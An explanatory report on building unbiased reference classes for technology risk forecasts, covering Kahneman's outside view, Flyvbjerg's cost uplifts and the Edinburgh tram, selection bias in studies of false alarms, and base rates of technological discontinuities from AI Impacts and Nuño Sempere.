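# Building Unbiased Reference Classes for Technology Risk Forecasts

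## What a reference class is and why its choice matters

A reference class, also called a comparison class, is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to a new case and uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. Insurers use one when they price a policy from the claims of earlier drivers of the same age, and doctors use one when they quote a survival rate. The base rate is the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred. A forecast based on such statistics takes the outside view, while one based on the details and causal workings of the new case (the plan, the people, the foreseeable obstacles) takes the inside view.

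New technologies have little or no track record, so forecasters are drawn to older cases as a guide, but the same lack of history makes those cases hard to use. Someone has to decide which older cases count as similar, and that decision can change the forecast substantially.

The terms go back to 1976 in Israel, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams that started from scratch had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about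 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average, yet his own written estimate, made minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the textbook was never used.

The story is weak evidence, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case "surely a fluke". There is also some experimental support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a study of new college students who, on average, expected to outperform 84% of their peers. When researchers asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for the same prediction, the average rating fell by 20%, though the group was still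 overconfident.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a working method with three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of similar past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison. The forecaster then finds the full distribution of outcomes in that class, not only the average, and finally places the new case within it. In Kahneman's story, the class was teams writing a curriculum from scratch. Of those teams, 40% failed and the others took seven to ten years. The new case was placed as "slightly worse than typical".

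A sampling frame is the list from which the cases come. In *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a forum post that reproduces a 1993 version of the story, Kahneman asked Fox to recall as many cases as he could, so the frame was Fox's memory. Ideally, it would be a register kept by people who were not thinking about the outcome.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the outcome to occur. For curriculum teams, it can simply be the number of teams, since each team either finishes or does not. Accidents have to be measured against operating time, because two accidents in 100 reactor-years is a rate 100 times as high as two in 10,000.

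The Brier score measures how accurate a probability forecast was. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*f* − *o*)², and lower is better. Suppose a member of the team had put 90% on a finished draft within 30 months. The draft took eight years, so the score is 0.81. A forecaster who followed Fox's cases and gave 5% would have scored 0.0025. But Fox's cases suggest only a 60% chance that the team would ever finish. The team did finish, so that forecast scores 0.16, while an optimist's forecast of 95% scores 0.0025. One question is little evidence of which forecaster is better, so researchers average the score over many questions.

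### Cost forecasts and the Edinburgh tram

The method has its longest record in public works, where there are many cases and the errors are mostly in the same direction. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reports average cost overruns, after inflation, of 44.7% for 58 rail projects, 33.8% for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for 167 roads. Nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg's two explanations are that planners may be sincerely too optimistic (optimism bias) or may distort the numbers to win approval (strategic misrepresentation).

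His remedy is an "uplift", a percentage that planners add to their own estimate. Let F(*x*) be the share of past projects in the class that overran by *x* or less. A client who accepts a risk *r* of going over budget finds the *x* at which F(*x*) = 1 − *r* and multiplies the estimate by 1 + *x*. Four fifths of the roads in Flyvbjerg's data overran by 32% or less. Under the guidance that the UK Department for Transport issued in 2004, a client who will accept only a 20% risk of overrun therefore budgets £132 million for a motorway estimated at £100 million. If the client accepts a 50% risk, the uplift for roads is 15%. For rail, the uplift is 57% at a 20% risk and 40% at a 50% risk. A 50% risk may suit a funder with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another, but a city building a single tram line can't offset an overrun this way.

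The first practical use was in Edinburgh in October 2004. The promoters of Tram Line 2 had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base estimate and got £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were low, because the uplifts are meant for projects that are ready for approval, and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

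Edinburgh eventually built a different line. The city merged Lines 1 and 2 and split the combined line into phases, so it is unfair to compare the £400 million with the final bill, though people do. The first phase was to run from the airport to Newhaven, with £545 million available and opening planned for 2011. According to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report published today* (2023), a shortened line opened in May 2014 at a reported cost of £776.7 million. The remaining 4.6 kilometers were built later, and Forster (2019), in *Flyvbjerg advises Edinburgh on costing tram line extension*, gives their expected cost as a further £207.3 million.

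*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) reviews the business cases and the guidance available at the time to examine how the planners chose their reference class. The tram could have gone into at least four classes.

| Class | Past cases | Cost overrun to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard civil engineering | 3 road projects | up to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 projects | up to 66% |
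| Rail | 46 projects | 40% at even odds, 57% at a 20% risk |
| Light rail in Britain and Ireland | 7 projects | none seen above 25% |

The gap between these figures mattered, even though the first two are upper bounds and not points on a distribution. In 2005 the available money exceeded the base estimate by 54%, enough to cover an overrun of 44% but not one of 57%. The planners classed the tram as standard civil engineering, along with two bypasses and a stretch of motorway. They then cut the 44% to 24%, because they said they were managing their 237 identified risks well, and claimed more than 95% certainty of staying within the funding. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the risk of exceeding the funding was 20% based on the rail class, four times as high. By the final business case of 2007, the allowance had fallen to 15% of construction cost, with no separate uplift for optimism.

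Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the eventual overrun at 52% in real terms, between the two rail figures, for a line that stopped short of its planned end. One project cannot show that rail was the right class, for the reason Kahneman gives about his textbook, but this one does show how a forecaster can use an official method and official data and still produce a reassuringly low estimate.

### One event, many classes

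Philosophers described the difficulty long before anyone used a reference class to estimate the cost of a tram line. The English logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866), observed that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of consumptives, which have different death rates. Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its modern form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). To give a single event a probability, one must first put it in a class, but different classes yield different probabilities and nothing in the event itself shows which class is right. He recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, though this rule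 has problems too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of reference class can change the failure rate. A company that already flies one rocket is about to launch a new model for the first time. Of 1,000 past launches of all kinds, 60 failed, a rate of 6%. Of those launches, 100 were the first flight of a new model, and 40 of these failed, a rate of 40%. Companies that already had a working rocket made 20 of those first flights, and 4 failed, a rate of 20%. All three rates are correct, and the coming launch belongs to all three classes. Narrowing the class first raised the rate and then lowered it.

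Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the problem is not limited to theories that define probability as a frequency. Theories that treat probability as a physical tendency, a logical relation or a degree of belief face their own versions of it, he held, unless they are too uninformative to guide anyone's decisions. Hájek thinks we can stop asking whether an event has one true probability apart from any class, because probability is always the probability of one thing given another. But the question of which class a person should act on remains open, and a forecaster has to answer it.

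Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reaches a similar conclusion from machine learning. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns that description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other traits could have given her a different figure.

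Checking forecasts against results gives only limited help in choosing a reference class. Höltgen calls forecasts calibrated on a set of events when their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Someone who gives each of the 1,000 launches a 6% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, expecting 60 failures and seeing 60. Over first flights alone, the same forecaster expects 6 failures and sees 40. Someone who gives every first flight a 40% chance of failure makes the same kind of mistake on first flights by experienced companies, expecting 8 failures and seeing 4. One can keep dividing the launches this way until each class holds only one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep such errors small when there are many similar predictions to make, but concedes that these tools cannot solve the problem for individual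 cases, which include many questions about new technology.

When two people disagree about such a case, each can name a class that favors their own conclusion and keep repeating it in reply to the other's. People who argue about forecasts call this reference class tennis. The Edinburgh planners gave a substantive reason for rejecting the non-standard class. They said its data ignored 40 years of experience with building light rail in Britain. Flyvbjerg and Budzier answered that a tram is more like a railway than a road. Both sides were arguing about similarity, not citing statistics. The suspicion that people chose their conclusion first spoils these exchanges. A participant in the online discussion *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* complained that people search selectively for a class that supports what they already think.

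### Two meanings of "unbiased"

A reference class can be unbiased in two senses, and a forecaster can achieve either without the other. In the first sense, cases enter the class regardless of how they turned out. A list of rail projects drawn from newspaper reports fails this test, because projects that overrun are more likely to make the news. In the second sense, the forecaster chooses the class regardless of the answer it gives. A forecaster who includes every road project in a complete government register passes the first test but fails the second if they chose roads because roads have low overruns.

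Flyvbjerg writes that reference class forecasting "bypasses" human bias by going straight to outcomes. This is fair for the second step, reading off the distribution. But the Edinburgh planners' optimism entered at the first step, through the choice of roads, and at the third, through the cut from 44% to 24%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that adjustments in the third step can bring optimism back unless they rest on objective evidence. Flyvbjerg also grants that choosing the class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, which have few precedents.

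Every procedure for choosing a reference class involves some judgment, because it needs a standard of similarity and the data do not supply one. Someone who follows the rule "use the narrowest class with enough cases" still has to decide how many cases are enough and which traits can be used to narrow the class. As David Manheim points out in *Multitudinous outside views*, if the choice of outside view is subjective, outside views begin to look as if they rest on inside views at every level.

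Analysts also have to decide how to measure each past project's outcome. For the Edinburgh tram, an analyst might record an overrun of 43%, based on the reported cost and the £545 million budget. But the public inquiry found that the council had charged some tram costs to other budgets and left out the cost of borrowing. The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures* reports that the inquiry's best estimate was £835.7 million. That makes the overrun 53%. Neither percentage accounts for the planned track that was not built.

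A forecaster can make these choices openly, and before seeing how they affect the forecast. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview from near the end of Kahneman's life in which he asks whether the reference class for a director's new film is the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He says there is no single answer and advises looking at more than one class. If they give different answers, "you need to do some more thinking".

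## How bias enters a set of comparison cases

A reference class can be badly biased even if nobody cheats. Someone who collects past cases has to think of them, decide which to keep and judge how each one turned out, and the outcome can affect their choices at every step.

Memorable cases come to mind first. Someone listing buildings that went over budget is likely to start with the Sydney Opera House. Its 1,400% cost overrun is the world record, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009). Adding it to nine projects that overran by 45% each, about the average for rail, raises the class average from 45% to about 180%.

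Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the outcome did or did not occur. The classic statement of the problem is "How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get" (1990) by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed labor unions, and inferred that repression helps growth. Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and found little sign of a relationship.

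The same mistake can greatly inflate a simple base rate. In an invented example, companies introduced 1,000 new technologies, and 50 of them caused serious harm. A researcher collects cases from books and news archives, which cover most of the harmful technologies but very few of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
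| Technologies in the archives | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Chance of appearing in the archives | 80% | 4.2% | 8% | |

Let *a* be the chance that a harmful case enters the collection and *b* the chance that a harmless one does. The odds of harm in the collection equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Here *a*/*b* is 19, which turns true odds of 1 to 19 into even odds. Collecting more cases in the same way does not reduce this bias. If there were 10,000 technologies with the same true rate, the archives would yield 800 cases instead of 80, but half would still be harmful, and the researcher would be more confident in the same wrong number. A researcher who knew *a*/*b* could divide the observed odds by it to recover the true odds, but estimating *a*/*b* requires some knowledge of the cases that nobody wrote about.

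Bias can also enter when a researcher draws the boundaries of the class after seeing the results. Someone listing serious nuclear accidents might leave out Chernobyl because the reactor was a Soviet design, Fukushima because a tsunami caused the accident, and Three Mile Island because little radiation escaped. Each exclusion has some justification, but together they remove the three best-known accidents. A researcher who wanted a high rate could find equally good reasons to include minor incidents.

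Even with a fixed list, someone has to code the outcomes, which means recording each result in a form that can be counted. The opera house's 1,400% overrun is measured against a budget of 7 million Australian dollars that politicians published to win approval. The architect's son, quoted by Flyvbjerg and his coauthors, says the real budget was eight times as large and the overrun only 100%. Coders will prefer the 1,400% figure if they want to show that planners mislead the public, or the 100% figure if they want to defend the builders.

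Finally, the records may contain only survivors or only disasters. A publisher's catalog lists finished textbooks, so it would omit the 40% of curriculum teams in Kahneman's story that never produced one. In contrast, every case study in the European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) covered a hazard that authorities had failed to act on in time. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

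### Twenty-six alarms

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, wanted to know what usually becomes of warnings like those about global warming. They used structured analogies, a method they had tested in 2007, in which experts propose similar past situations and a fixed rule turns the outcomes into a forecast. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, gives three criteria for inclusion:

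- The alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe from the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
- Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- Calls for strong action accompanied it.

Twenty-six of the 71 proposed analogies met the criteria. They range from Malthus's warning about population and famine in 1798 to fears about cell phone towers in 2008. Green reports that none of the alarming forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20 of them. He predicted that the alarm over global warming would also end in harm.

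Much of this procedure is good practice. Green and Armstrong searched the literature, published their criteria and appealed for nominations from people who took the warming forecasts seriously. But they had reached a view of the subject before they began. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), their testimony to a US congressional committee, says that they first concluded that the alarm was "the product of an anti-scientific political movement" and then turned to analogies to forecast how the movement would end. Green and Armstrong coded the 26 cases themselves, though independently of each other. They called the findings preliminary and said they would seek codings from other people.

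They asked experts for other situations of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm", and this wording may also have biased the nominations. People often use "alarm" for warnings they think are exaggerated, so the experts may not have thought of warnings that everyone now accepts.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the criteria but not how Green and Armstrong applied them. In a blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he checked the two cases he knew something about, power lines and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong scored accuracy as +1 for an accurate forecast, 0 for little or no effect, and −1 for an effect in the wrong direction. They gave radon −1, which taken literally means that radon in the home saves lives. They also gave power lines −1, although Gelman's impression was that most experts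 think power lines have no effect on cancer, which would be a 0.

Gelman also disputed the claim that radon policy had done harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency mainly advises people to test their homes and fix those with high readings, and he thought most observers would say that this saves lives at a reasonable cost. More broadly, he objected that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, whereas the feared effects of global warming have no such clear limit. He suggested that the authors start over if they wanted to continue the project.

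In the comments, a reader named Phil argued that the radon forecast deserved +1, because the best studies find more lung cancer at around the level where the government recommends action. Another reader noticed that none of the 26 cases had a +1.

Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, repeated the result after Gelman's post without answering him, though they again invited other people to submit ratings. They now describe the effect of radon in homes as "small, or non-existent", which is a 0 on their own scale and partly supports Gelman's complaint. Correcting the rating to 0 would not change the main result, since a 0 is still not an accurate forecast, but Phil's correction would change it.

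The chapter also classes warnings about asbestos, lead in gasoline, second-hand smoke and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) as false alarms. Health agencies recognize the first three as dangerous, and atmospheric scientists agree that CFCs damage the ozone layer. So the search did find warnings that proved right, but the coding reduced the number of accurate ones to zero. The coding also undercuts a claim that Green and Armstrong made in an early abstract, which the blog Hockey Schtick reposted in *Paper* (2010). They wrote that their findings did not seem to depend on which analogies they included. This is bound to be true when no case is coded as accurate, because dropping any ten of the 26 would still leave no accurate ones.

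Governments phased out CFCs, so nobody saw what would have happened if their use had continued. A coder who checks only whether the predicted harm occurred will count a successful warning as a false alarm.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a serious suspected risk before the science is settled. Critics say this leads to many false positives, meaning regulations against risks that turn out not to exist. The team searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false positive, of which they accepted four.

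The European Environment Agency published an updated version, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in its second *Late Lessons* volume in 2013. The chapter counts a case as a false positive only if regulators acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and used individual studies only when they found neither.

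The table below gives a count of their case list, with the clearest overlaps with Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Also on Green and Armstrong's list |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos, CFCs, DDT, mercury in fish, radon, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Electromagnetic fields, mad cow disease |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Fluoride in water, vaccines and autism |
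| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | None |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | None |
| False positive | 4 | None |

Green and Armstrong's list includes none of the four false positives: the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, years of US reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

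If Green and Armstrong had coded the seven overlapping "real risks" as accurate warnings, their result would have been 7 in 26, or 27%, instead of zero. But they scored the forecast, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether the hazard was real. Green and Armstrong say the Environmental Protection Agency forecast up to 30,000 lung cancer deaths a year from radon, whereas Gelman puts the accepted figure at several thousand cancers. By those figures, the hazard was real but the forecast was too high.

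Hansen and Tickner's result also depends heavily on definitions. Four false alarms out of 88 is 5%. If the 11 alarms that led to no regulation were also groundless and counted as false, the share would be 17%. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless as well, it would be 53%. Hansen and Tickner write that they developed the categories for rejected cases after analyzing all 88, so they already knew the results when they drew some of the boundaries. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

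In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argues that the team classified many highly uncertain risks as "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. In his view, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria this loose can lead researchers to classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives. The objection has some force, because the "real risk" category includes the flavor enhancer monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally regard as safe in normal amounts.

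The list of 88 cases is incomplete. Most came from four books, three of them by critics of health scares or regulation. Nearly a third cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which left out well-founded scares by design. A needless rule that never attracted a critic would not be on the list. The cases can therefore show how often critics' accusations hold up, and even on Cox's view many do not, but measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require a list of all precautionary regulations. Hansen and Tickner nonetheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with hazards that regulators missed, though they did not search for the two kinds of error in the same way.

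The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better list. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 with about 30 years of hindsight. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified them in the 1970s, so he could not have picked cases based on how the next three decades of science would turn out. Mazur found both true and false warnings. Those that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The list still omits hazards that never caused a public controversy, and Mazur himself judged which warnings were true.

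### The dispute over cost-overrun data

Construction researchers have a similar argument about the figures behind Flyvbjerg's uplifts, which come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), a study of 258 transport projects. In *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013), Flyvbjerg describes the data as the largest and best dataset up to that time, but the sample was not random. The team used projects with reliable cost data that it could get, and argued that this probably made the overruns look too small, since managers with bad results have a reason to withhold their figures. The bias could also run the other way, because public inquiries and audits publish detailed costs for projects that went badly. Without a full list of projects, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

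Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack both the study's methods and its conclusion that planners who underestimate costs are either deluded or lying. They call that a false choice, given how governments buy large projects. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, add that the data behind the psychological explanation rest on "methodological artifacts". According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), Love's own explanation puts more weight on the project's scope and content and less on people's behavior.

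This disagreement about causes affects what counts as an overrun. Suppose a government approves a rail line at £100 million. During design, the planners add a station and sign a contract for £130 million, and the final bill is £143 million. The overrun is 43% if measured from approval, the baseline Flyvbjerg uses, but 10% if measured from the contract. Those who favor the contract baseline would say that most of the increase paid for a bigger project and had little to do with a bad estimate.

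Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied in "Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun" (2018), accusing Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui of mixing inconsistent baselines and relying on oddly chosen samples and on data with the outliers removed. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues also complained of statistical errors in their 2019 reply, *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo had already argued that planners systematically underestimate the risk of scope changes, so a good forecast would have allowed for them.

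For a government deciding whether to approve a project, Flyvbjerg's baseline is more useful, because the government needs the forecast at approval. Removing projects whose scope grew would select on the outcome, because scope growth is one way projects go over budget. A contractor bidding on a finished design needs the overrun measured from the contract, and would bid too high using Flyvbjerg's larger figure. Neither has to settle whether earlier planners were lying, as long as the new project faces the same pressures as the old ones. They still have to check what the new estimate already includes. If the planners have set aside money for changes in scope, adding Flyvbjerg's full uplift would count that risk twice.

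## Listing every case from an independent source

Allan Mazur judged controversies that another researcher had already listed. A forecaster can get the same protection on purpose, by taking cases from a list that someone else made for another reason and counting all of them. There are five steps:

1. Choose a sampling frame that its compilers made for another purpose, such as a government register, a product catalog or the index of an encyclopedia.
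2. Define the unit (a technology, a project, a year of operation) and the outcome, clearly enough that two people working separately would usually agree.
3. Take every entry or, if there are too many, a random sample.
4. Look up each entry and code its outcome.
5. Keep the negatives, meaning the entries in which the outcome did not occur, and count separately any entries that the records leave unclear.

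The frame does not need to be complete. A frame with only a tenth of all technologies would not bias the estimated rate of harm if it included a tenth of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones.

Random sampling keeps researchers from starting with the entries they recognize, which would reintroduce a bias toward memorable cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 technologies, a random sample of 80 would contain about four harmful ones, compared with the 40 in the archives. Harmless technologies are dull to research because few people write about harms that did not happen, but they make up most of the denominator.

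Two attempts to count how often technologies jump ahead of their trend show how much the frame matters.

### A search for jumps

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, researchers collected past jumps in technology to help judge whether AI will make one. They call a jump a discontinuity and measure it in years of earlier progress. Suppose the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If *x*₀ is the old record, *x*₁ the new one, *r* the earlier yearly gain and *t* the years between the two records, the size of the discontinuity is

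*D* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*r* − *t*

For a trend that grows exponentially at rate *k*, the first term becomes ln(*x*₁/*x*₀)/*k*. If the 600 units had been growing by a third of 1% a year (also 2 units a year at the start), the same jump would be about 81 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, not just from a few scattered points. The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32%, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all the large, robust discontinuities, among them the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.

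AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% does not estimate how often technologies jump. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports gathering about ninety suggestions, many of them through questions on Facebook and Quora and a bounty for discontinuous technologies. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favored measures that looked likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. They followed no formal procedure for selecting cases, and write that the 32% could "at best" indicate an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. However, they studied some trends over only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would lower the figure.

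An upper bound can still be useful if it is low enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the search to support its claim that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard on improvement. But Katja Grace, who worked on the search, wrote in an AI Impacts update that the findings had led her to think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. One reason was that the team kept finding jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

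The results also depend on the measures and trend lines the researchers chose. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships, which the team used as a stand-in for all ships, fit a steeper curve that accelerates toward infinity. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

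The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a discontinuity of about 350 years in crossing speed. Airplanes had already been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed did not affect this measure until one could fly far enough to cross. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

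The rate also depends on the unit counted. The 38 trends overlap, since several measure the height of tall structures and one flight set records for both passengers and military loads. The ten events fall in nine of the 21 areas, so an analyst who counted areas would report 43% instead of 32%.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, including aviation, candle making, condoms and perpetual motion machines, and asked whether each had ever had a discontinuity. Wikipedia's editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities when they made the list, so he could treat the result as a rough base rate. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated the discontinuities in 12 technologies (24% of the list) as big.

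With a random sample of 50, a result of 24% would be compatible with a true share of roughly 14% to 37%. But the list is not quite a random sample. Wikipedia is more likely to have a history page for a technology that succeeded, so the list probably includes few failed inventions, although perpetual motion is one. Some entries also overlap, such as rockets and spaceflight, which each count as a technology with a big discontinuity.

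The larger weakness is the coding, because Sempere set no numerical threshold. He read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and used his judgment. This let him include technologies that lack good data, but his standard shifted from case to case. The jump was a fall in price for aluminium, the speed of Ford's production for the automobile, and the growth in use after about 1850 for petroleum. He suspected that someone as interested in discontinuities as he was would see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

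A participant in a later online discussion objected to several of the 12. Use of petroleum may have soared, but that happens whenever a technology replaces a worse one, and it need not mean a jump in what people can do. Radar improved quickly during the Second World War because governments put so much effort into it. The transistor entry referred to the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, which was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another participant added that the cost of computing kept falling at about the same pace when the MOSFET arrived in 1959. Sempere had coded the transistor only as a "maybe", but still counted it among the 12. Without these three, the share with a big discontinuity falls to 18%.

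Sempere's 24% and AI Impacts' 32% measure different things, as a member of the AI Impacts team explained in the comments on Sempere's results. AI Impacts had filtered technologies in stages. People suggested candidates, the team dropped the weak ones after some quick research, and then it collected data on the rest and kept the discontinuities that were large and robust. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed the later stages. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would count as strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that about 8% of technologies have a large robust discontinuity. Sempere had reached the same figure by assuming that a third of his 12 would hold up under closer study.

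The two projects had eight technologies in common, which allowed a small check. Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three. Three out of seven is 43%, which would raise the 8% to about 10%. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle the question. If the true rate were 32%, the chance of finding exactly three in eight would be 27%, about the same as the chance of finding two.

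They also discussed whether the list mixed broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category contains more technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump. If each technology independently has a probability *q* of jumping, the chance of at least one jump in a category of *m* technologies is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. When *q* is 5%, this chance is 5% for a category of one, 23% for five and 64% for 20. The AI Impacts researcher argued that the base rate for single technologies could therefore be much lower than the rate for categories.

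Sempere answered that a breakthrough in one small part of a broad field might barely move the whole field, which would work in the opposite direction. He then sorted his entries by breadth and found big discontinuities in 5 of 21 broad categories and 7 of 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%. This gives the objection some support, but the groups are small and Sempere decided which categories felt broad after he had coded the outcomes.

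### Years in which nothing happened

A figure such as 24% covers a technology's whole history, but forecasters usually want the chance of a jump within a certain number of years. Sempere first averaged the time from the earliest mention of a technology to its first big discontinuity and got 1,055 years, or about a 0.1% chance a year. He thought this made jumps look too rare today, because aviation, aluminium and printing have histories going back millennia.

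He therefore left out printing, whose jump came around 1450, and measured the waiting times for the others from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. The 11 remaining waiting times, in years, were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163. They average 88 years, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year.

But all 11 of those technologies had a big discontinuity. The average leaves out the 38 that had none, even though each of them could have had one in any year of its existence. A yearly rate has to count their exposure as well:

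rate = first jumps ÷ years in which a first jump could have happened

The following calculation is this report's own, not Sempere's. The 11 waiting times add up to 969 years. If the other 38 technologies were all exposed from 1750 to 2020, they add 38 × 270 = 10,260 years. That makes 11 jumps in about 11,200 years, or 0.1% a year, a tenth of the earlier figure. This rate is a lower bound because many of the 38, such as television and nanotechnology, began long after 1750. If the 38 averaged 100 years of exposure, the rate would be 0.23%. The chance of a jump over 20 years is 18% at a rate of 1% a year, about 4.5% at 0.23%, and 2% at 0.1%.

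Sempere's 1% is conditional on the technology having a discontinuity at some point. He then multiplied it by a 10% chance of a large robust discontinuity to get 0.1% a year overall. This is better than using the 1% alone, but the waiting times are still too short, because a technology that will first jump in 2100 currently counts as one that never jumps, and the average includes only those that jumped sooner. If a third of big discontinuities are large and robust, as he assumed, the full exposure gives between 0.03% and 0.08% a year.

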